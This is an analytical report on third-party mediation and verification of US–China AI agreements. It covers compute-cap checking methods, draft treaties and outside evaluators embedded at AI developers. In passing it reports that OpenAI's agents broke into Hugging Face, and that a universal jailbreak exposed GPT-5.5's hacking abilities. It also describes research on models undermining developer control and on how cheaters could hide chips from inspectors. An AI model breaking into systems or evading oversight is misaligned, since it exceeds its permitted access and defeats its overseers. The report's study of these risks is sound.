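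| South Korea | The 2024 AI summit | Host | Military alliance | Bought over half of its chip exports in 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | No known offer | None yet | Buys American chips under licence | Trade; both in the BRICS group |

Singapore has done the most of any outside broker. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including some from American and Chinese universities and from leading AI companies. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and keeping them under control. People from rival countries could agree on it fairly easily, because a research agenda doesn't require anyone to slow down or disclose a secret. The agreement also committed only the participants and did not bind their governments.

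Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country couldn't outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it concentrated on creating an environment of trust. A GovInsider article, *In a two-horse AI race*, calls Singapore a "neutral bridge", but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked it to act as one. GovInsider also reports that the US government barred non-Americans from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. While such a ban lasts, a Singaporean laboratory can't test the models that China would most want tested.

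Switzerland has experience as a messenger and has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals and a working trade channel, so they don't currently need a messenger. Better preparation for talks would help them more. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. He thinks the governments should do that groundwork themselves, but a host could do some of it if both asked.

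India's AI summit shows how little a government concedes by attending one. The United States sent a delegation to New Delhi in February 2026, but its leader, Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI there. He also welcomed the fact that the summits, originally named for "AI Safety", were now named for "AI Impact". Washington accepted India as the host of a meeting on a subject Washington preferred, which is weak evidence that it would accept India as a mediator. China might object more strongly, since Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020.

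South Korea has hosted AI diplomacy and, in Busan in October 2025, a meeting between Trump and Xi. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that both sides said afterwards that they would continue to cooperate on AI. South Korea provided the occasion because it was chairing APEC that year, and China did the same in Shenzhen in 2026 without becoming a mediator.

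Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have mediated more recently, in the talks between the United States and Iran. But both want American chips for large data centres, and Washington decides who gets them. The United States relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates in July 2026 after their support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If that was a reward, Beijing may reasonably expect an Emirati mediator to side with Washington.

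Oman has kept more distance from Washington on AI. It is the only Gulf monarchy among WAICO's first 29 members, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. It also carried messages between the United States and Iran for years, so it might suit Washington and Beijing as a messenger, but it has much less of the technical expertise needed to draft or check an agreement.

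### Can a middle power certify what rivals can't check?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that mistrust between the great powers gives middle powers influence. She calls these countries "technological swing states", meaning countries with technical capacity and enough flexibility to work with both sides. Her argument has four steps:

1. Large AI models are hard to understand, even for their developers. In one well-known case, a program labelled huskies as wolves because the pictures had snow in the background. Tools that try to explain a model's answers afterwards can contradict each other.
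2. Companies and governments also keep models secret, for profit and for security.
3. Regulators therefore check procedures instead of the model's inner workings. They rely on test records, audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve a medicine on the results of trials without fully knowing how it works.
4. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a middle power with trusted institutions can gain influence by certifying them.

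The first three steps are plausible, and Tran supports them with American, Chinese and European rules. The fourth is much less certain. The Cold War superpowers couldn't trust each other's word about missiles either, but they sent their own inspectors instead of asking Sweden or India to certify compliance.

Opacity also makes a certificate less informative. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new American model is dangerous in some specific way. A laboratory in Singapore has a test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and passes every safe one. If the model passes, China's estimate should fall to

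(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 per cent.

Now suppose China also sees a 25 per cent chance that Washington has pressed the laboratory to pass anything. A dangerous model would then pass 55 per cent of the time, and a certificate would lower China's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 19 per cent. But if models are so hard to understand that the test catches just 10 per cent of dangerous ones, even an honest certificate would leave the estimate at 28 per cent. In this example, a poor test weakens the certificate more than doubts about the laboratory do. Rivals want a certifier because models are hard to understand, but that difficulty also limits what the certifier can tell them.

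Tran's analogy with medicines has a similar weakness. A drug regulator can demand trial data from a company and keep the drug off the market until the company provides them. Singapore can't make an American or Chinese developer hand over an unreleased model. Singapore would need consent from the developer and probably from its government, which rivals are reluctant to give.

Tran's three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors and depends on both the United States and China. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. She calls this strategy "delay and hedging", and it gave the companies time. But South Korea was bargaining with Washington for its own firms, and this led to no agreement between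 the United States and China. Its position was also fragile, since the Trump administration signalled in 2025 that it might withdraw the waivers.

Singapore fits the theory best because it has built the kind of institutions a certifier would need. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and has tried to connect it with the OECD's principles, international technical standards and its neighbours' data rules. Industry groups have adopted the framework as a template. Through this work Singapore influences how companies and smaller countries manage AI, but Tran gives no example of Washington or Beijing relying on a Singaporean certificate to judge the other's conduct.

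In Tran's account, India mainly influences the language used to discuss AI. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion towards development and inclusion, terms that she says later appeared in other negotiations. India also works on AI principles with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, but it can't mediate between Washington and Beijing there because China isn't a member.

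Tran's cases document domestic rules, hosting, agenda-setting and one government's success in getting exemptions, but not mediation between the United States and China. She describes the study as selective and an initial exploration, and says it offers no fully specified causal theory. A better test of mediation would be whether both governments agreed to accept the same outside laboratory's result, even on one narrow matter such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

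### Unofficial talks

Both governments have tolerated unofficial, track-two dialogues, whose ideas officials can later adopt or ignore. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing run the one Edelman attends. He says it gives governments "total deniability". It also saves them work, since officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study. Sun, at Tsinghua, calls track two "an important supplementary channel". He suggests that unofficial experts could begin to define which strategic weapons, besides nuclear ones, should stay under human control.

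Most of these dialogues don't include an outsider, though. Brookings, an American think tank, runs one with Tsinghua, a Chinese university. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, runs another with the China-U.S. Green Fund. These are small-scale direct negotiations between people who can't commit anyone, and they give little evidence of whether either government would accept a third party.

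Two other series of talks come closer to mediation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China, North America and Europe since 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The other series was private. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had convened Chinese experts and staff from American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in Geneva twice in 2023. American and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. Both governments were evidently prepared to let a private outsider host such talks, at least when no participant could sign an agreement.

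It is harder to show that track-two talks have led to official agreements. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) allows a partial test because it lists what participants asked for before the official dialogue resumed.

| Recommendation, October 2025 | What the two governments had announced by the end of November 2026 |
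|---|---|
| Official talks on AI safety, focused on compatible testing methods | A regular dialogue; Washington expects to exchange testing practices |
| No cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure | No such pledge |
| Joint work on red lines at the UN and elsewhere, with Britain, Canada and Singapore invited to discuss extreme risks | No joint initiative; Washington opposes global governance of AI |
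| A dialogue of leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control | No such dialogue |

The governments took up the first recommendation at least in part, but they had already tried official AI talks in 2024 and had little need for experts to suggest them. The group's AI recommendations don't include the governments' most concrete result, the channel for AI incidents. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, recommended incident notices in May 2026, but officials had been discussing an emergency line since 2023, and they attributed its revival to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model.

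This leaves resemblance and timing as the main evidence of influence, and both have other explanations. An official text that reused a track-two group's wording, or a negotiator who credited such a group, would be much stronger evidence. Edelman says only that he hopes such talks contribute "better ideas than would otherwise be available". The National Committee's group asked in 2025 for a formal link to official talks, which suggests it didn't have one.

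The third recommendation still suggests that some well-connected Chinese experts don't think an American alliance disqualifies an outside country. The Chinese participants agreed to invite Britain and Canada, both American allies, as well as Singapore. But they weren't speaking for Beijing, and the invitation was to join a discussion, which requires much less of China than letting those countries check anything.

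The same group also found a problem that an outside drafter could help with. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", while American specialists use "AI security" for a narrower set of dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the two governments promised to report "safety incidents" to each other, a Chinese official could think the promise covered a stolen model or a data leak, which an American official would not have thought to include.

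## Would governments let a third party check limits on compute?

A limit on compute would require much more of a third party than an incident hotline does. Each government decides what to tell the other over a hotline, and the third party only has to help them agree on when to call. Under a compute limit, each government would want evidence that the other hadn't secretly trained a bigger model than the agreement allowed. Someone would have to collect that evidence from data centres that both governments consider vital to their security, and whoever did so could learn a lot of other things there.

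### Why a checker would need to know so much

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody could use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes this figure as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above it, until the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

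Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. A company that gets about 40 per cent of this has 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second from each chip. With 100,000 chips, it reaches the cap in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

Suppose the company declares 90,000 chips and hides the other 10,000. The hidden chips alone could break the cap in about 289 days, ten times as long as all 100,000 would take, even if the company used every declared chip as promised. The checker therefore has to know how many chips the company has, where they are and what it uses them for.

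Even after finding all the chips, a checker would need to know how they had been used. In a year, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the cap is only 8 per cent of that, so the checker would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the chips' working time to rule out a forbidden run. For a million chips, the figure is over 99 per cent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this process "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the checker tests the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

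Ten thousand chips are also easy to lose track of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so 10,000 would be about 0.05 per cent of them. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites, and identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total.

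A check on China's compute would need the consent of other countries, even if only the United States and China had signed the agreement, because some of the chips China uses are abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI compute came from chips that Chinese companies used remotely, particularly in South-East Asia.

Checking also gets harder as training methods improve. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), have drafted a treaty. It cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). At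 that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. If governments lowered the cap to match, a cheat could break it in 289 days with only about 370 hidden chips.

### What each method would expose

Most of the proposed methods appear in Scher and Thiergart's survey or in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

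The table also covers declarations, inspections and re-running past work. Its entries on secrets and on who would hold the data are partly inferences, because a treaty could assign the same data to different bodies.

| Method | What it could expose | Who would probably hold the data | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Number and location of chips; plans for new models | Neutral body, unless the treaty shares them with the rival | Yes, but easy to falsify |
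| Inspections | Layout, capacity and security of data centres | Neutral or rival inspectors | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Satellites and heat sensors | Position and rough size of large sites | Rival state | Yes, for large sites |
| Cable taps and power sensors | Timing of training; with taps, possibly code and models | Sealed device | No |
| Measures inside chips | Location and record of work | The chip itself, which reports a summary | Some features exist, but not secure enough |
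| Re-running past work | Code, training data and the model | Computers that both sides guard | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Neutral body or rival state | Yes, but of uncertain value |

Declarations are useful mainly because a checker can compare them with other evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. These governments would therefore be asking a rival to prove something they can't yet check at home.

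Inspectors could count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Inspectors would learn the site's capacity but wouldn't have to read any code, so a neutral body could do the work fairly safely. They wouldn't learn what the chips were computing, though.

Limits on cables might solve part of that problem without exposing much more. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions in text requires far less. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. At the speed in the example, one such group would need about 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An inspector could check the cables without seeing the model. The method suits only data centres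 whose owners are willing to give up large-scale training there. It would also be less effective for enforcing a lower cap, since one group could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 226 days.

Satellites can monitor data centres without any government's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, partly from the cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, so the hidden tenth in the example would be right at the limit, and a cheat could split it between two smaller buildings to stay below it. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or other heavy computing.

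Monitoring devices could make these checks more precise. A cable tap would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator had declared. Engineers could fit taps to existing chips, whereas some other designs need new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, so that the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trusted. Someone would still have to analyse this raw evidence of what the chips had done.

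A third party could check a company's declared computing by repeating some of it and seeing whether the results match. Suppose a company disguises a forbidden run as ordinary jobs that take up 8 per cent of its chips' time. The checker divides the year's work into 10,000 equal pieces and re-runs 50 chosen at random. If every false piece fails the test, the chance of missing the forbidden run is 0.92<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.5 per cent. Re-running 50 pieces takes 0.5 per cent of the original computing, so 500 chips could check the work of 100,000.

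The checker's computers would need the company's code and data, and often the model too. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which they admit is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data that a cheater has designed to pass a partial re-run.

Chips could also prove their own location by answering signals from several servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km from the server. A defence ministry might prefer this check because it reveals a chip's region but not the building. But each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

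A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. He concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

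Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they might uncover a secret site that satellites had missed. Their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. These methods could also expose more than a camera would, because an engineer who knows where the hidden chips are probably also knows how the company trains its models.

### A neutral agency or inspections by the rivals

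Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would begin by testing advanced models, building on the network of national safety institutes. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance. Finally, the agency would introduce audits and inspections of data centres on a trial basis. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the agency would check that the regulation was adequate.

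A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give governments a reason to cooperate, because countries without certified regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, compared with between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control.

A country that depends on imported chips might well accept these terms. The United States would gain less from them, since American companies design most of the chips. China might admit inspectors in exchange for chips it can't currently buy, but only if the United States relaxed its export controls. China could also doubt the agency's neutrality, because the agency would grow out of a network that China didn't help to found, and Belfield discusses the agency alongside a plan for the United States and its allies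 to build frontier AI together.

The draft treaty relies much less on neutral officials. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would collect declarations, track chips and coordinate inspections. The council could dismiss the body's director at any time, and each council member could veto the body's decisions.

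The treaty's limits are also far stricter than the cap in the example:

- Nobody could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a new model. A thousand H100s would reach that in 29 days, and 100 would reach it in 289.
- Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
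- Countries would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their cap would therefore require checkers to find clusters of a size that Scher and colleagues doubt anyone can find reliably. They also propose banning some AI research, partly because better methods would make small clusters more dangerous.

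The treaty also lets the United States and China run independent verification programmes through their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe each government would insist on analysing the evidence itself, much as the superpowers did when they checked each other's missiles. The body would therefore act more as a shared source of information than as a neutral judge. It couldn't keep an American company's secrets from Beijing, though it might keep a Brazilian company's secrets from the public.

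Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected secret site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council agreed by consensus. The United States or China could therefore apparently block a search of its own territory. Both would still have to accept inspectors at declared sites, but the power to search for hidden chips would constrain these two countries, which matter most, less than it would constrain others.

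Belfield's agency would be easier to accept at first because it starts with tests and adds inspections later. But in those early years it couldn't detect the hidden tenth of a company's chips. The draft treaty might detect them, but it would require admitting the rival's inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for this and suggest starting with transparency measures.

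A neutral body may be most useful at the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count most new chips there without entering an American or Chinese data centre, but this wouldn't locate the millions already in use. Inspectors would also need access to China's own factories, and to Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the nuclear inspections that Taiwan allows under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

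### Can inspectors find cheating without learning secrets?

Inspection and secrecy conflict because the evidence inspectors need is often useful to spies too. A detailed record of a data centre's power use could help reveal a forbidden training run, but it could also show a rival how often and how efficiently a company trains models. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that progress on one side of this problem can make the other side worse. Better AI analysis, for instance, would help inspectors detect violations, but also infer secrets from data they had collected legitimately.

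More technology can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements, and the War on the Rocks article points out that neither came from a seismologist. Domestic opponents of an AI agreement could similarly use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks than the other side would allow.

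The usual answer to fears of espionage is managed access, in which the host controls where inspectors go and what they see, as long as the inspectors can still answer the agreed question. The draft treaty applies a version of this by requiring both the host and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. At monitored training runs, inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices. Managed access should work well for counting chips, since a host can cover the screens and leave the racks visible. It works less well for checking how the chips are used, because the evidence is in the code and data that the host wants to hide.

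Theft of a model's weights would be a more serious loss. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has most of what the developer paid for. A checker that re-runs training may need those weights. Inspectors can't remove the missiles they measure, but a single leak from a verification computer could give a rival the whole model.

Sealed equipment could reduce this risk. The verification computers could stay in the host's country, under guards from both sides, and release only a short result such as "matches the declaration". Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard the IAEA applies to its seals and cameras. That standard is reasonable for a meter, because a broken seal would prompt an investigation, but an investigation would do little to help a company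 whose model weights had already been stolen.

Each side would also suspect the other's equipment. An American company wouldn't connect a Chinese device to its best models, and China wouldn't rely on readings from an American device. Baker and colleagues therefore propose devices that both sides examine, and call for open designs for the security features in chips. To check that the finished devices matched the design, each side could choose some at random and take them apart. If one device in 10 contained a hidden transmitter, dismantling 20 would reveal at least one about 88 per cent of the time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any future US government project to build human-level AI work with other countries on verification standards.

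A neutral country could help by manufacturing the devices, storing them before installation and supervising the random selection. It would never need to see the code or the models, so each rival would have much less to fear from it than from an inspector. The rivals would still have to trust the design, and the devices aren't ready.

Military data centres are harder to inspect. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries may think this unfair. The limited access also makes these sites an obvious place to hide a violation. If a government kept 10,000 chips in a military site that inspectors could barely enter, it could reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> in 289 days without hiding the building.

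Accurate declarations could also help an attacker, an objection Iran has made to nuclear inspections. The draft treaty's register would give Washington and Beijing the location of every significant cluster of AI chips. Another clause would permit military action against the hardware as a last resort if they had credible evidence of a violation. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. A smaller country might reasonably see the register as a list of targets, even if the officials who kept it were honest.

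The country with more compute may refuse for the simpler reason that it expects to win. War on the Rocks accepts that a government wouldn't want monitoring if it thought a large lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage. Monitoring is more attractive when neither side is sure a lead will last, because both then benefit from warning of the other's progress.

How much the country with more chips would lose depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one country has a million chips and its rival has 200,000. Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, the first could complete about 126 runs of that size a year and the second about 25. The first country could no longer train a much larger model than its rival, but it could still try more ideas and serve more users. A limit on total compute would take away that advantage too. Better inspectors wouldn't make up for the lost lead, so a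 broker would have to offer the leading government something else.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have responded officially to the draft treaty, Belfield's agency or any other plan for third-party checks on compute. The two governments may have discussed the subject privately. Their actions on related matters give only a rough idea of how they might respond.

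The United States' November 2026 rule on rented computing requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule collects some of the same information as a compute agreement would, but it does not let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

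In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect AI companies' training data and algorithms, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing access during development. Beijing could therefore supply detailed declarations, but it is unclear from its domestic rules whether it would let a foreign body verify those declarations.

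The draft treaty would be a poor test of whether either government objects to third parties, because a government that wanted to keep building more powerful AI would reject it no matter who checked compliance. Reagan's refusal to stop nuclear tests was hard to interpret for the same reason. An offer by a neutral body to count chips at a few declared sites in each country, without seeing any code, would be a much better test. Inspectors could do that with existing methods, and neither government would have to slow its AI development.

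## Which outsiders have AI developers let in?

AI developers have let outsiders see more of their work than governments have of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic now give some outside researchers office space and access to unreleased models, and Google and Meta have let outsiders test models that only their own staff use. Nearly all these outsiders are evaluators who examine one company at a time, usually by invitation, and report on its models or safety practices.

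### From remote tests to desks in the office

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its outside testers had included the American and British government institutes and three independent laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

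METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked with more of the leading developers than most evaluators, but its freedom to publish has varied a lot. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and let METR read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence became public, but METR said they had no editorial control. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has also given METR access for its work, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

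Government testers need the companies' consent too. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign with both the institute and its American counterpart. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in six hours the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, that would have given users access to GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The institute had no legal power to insist on another test, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

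In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. They had two days on site at first and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

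### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, which would let them watch models develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

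The companies reportedly sought more control in private than their public statements suggested. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the article didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

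On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for giving access to METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

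Anthropic gives other evaluators much less access at first. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three access tiers, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access after the review, so an evaluator can earn access in steps.

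OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results.)
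- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees write to each other. If an employee OpenAI hasn't cleared in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive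 conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Even so, the pilot is much larger than the Hugging Face investigation, which took three people six days, or at most 18 working days. Apollo's six people will put in about 500 if they work full time for four months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and the projects worthwhile, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That was one of the main things embedded evaluators were supposed to do.

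The table sets these arrangements beside what other developers have accepted.

| Developer | Outsider | Role | Access | Power to publish | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Investigate the Hugging Face incident | Six days on site | Published a report | Yes |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Look for models that resist control | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions | Yes |
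| OpenAI | Transluce | Review internal tests | A few models and tests for six weeks | Own report, without results on internal-only models | Yes |
| OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Test hacking ability and safeguards | GPT-5.5, but no full test of the final safeguards | Reported the jailbreak | Yes |
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks and practices | Similar to an employee's | No veto on findings; narrow redactions | Yes |
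| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review biological and chemical risks | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Yes |
| Google and Meta | METR | Assess risks from internal AI agents | Best internal models, with their reasoning | No editorial control by the companies; they approve private evidence | Yes |
| xAI | METR | Evaluate models | Models and free use of them | No special terms announced | Yes |
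| Leading Chinese developers | State regulators | Enforce the law | Training data and algorithms on demand | Up to the state | No |

The main difference between Chinese developers and the others is that the state checks their models. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. American or British laboratories can test them without asking the developer, so we can learn little from such tests about whether the developer would have agreed.

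### An accord, a code and an audit law

The American government has encouraged outside evaluation without requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

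The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. A company could comply by hiring an accountant for a week or by giving METR six desks in its offices. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have let in embedded evaluators by the end of November 2026.

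The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

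The safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a 20-working-day public call, and couldn't appoint one. The second exception could matter a good deal, because only a few groups can do this work and several are already busy inside American companies.

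The EU's code is also relevant to mediation because most of the leading American developers accepted a text that outsiders had written. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. The developers weren't bargaining as equals, though, since the AI Act would have applied to them anyway, and a company that refused the code still had to prove its compliance in another way.

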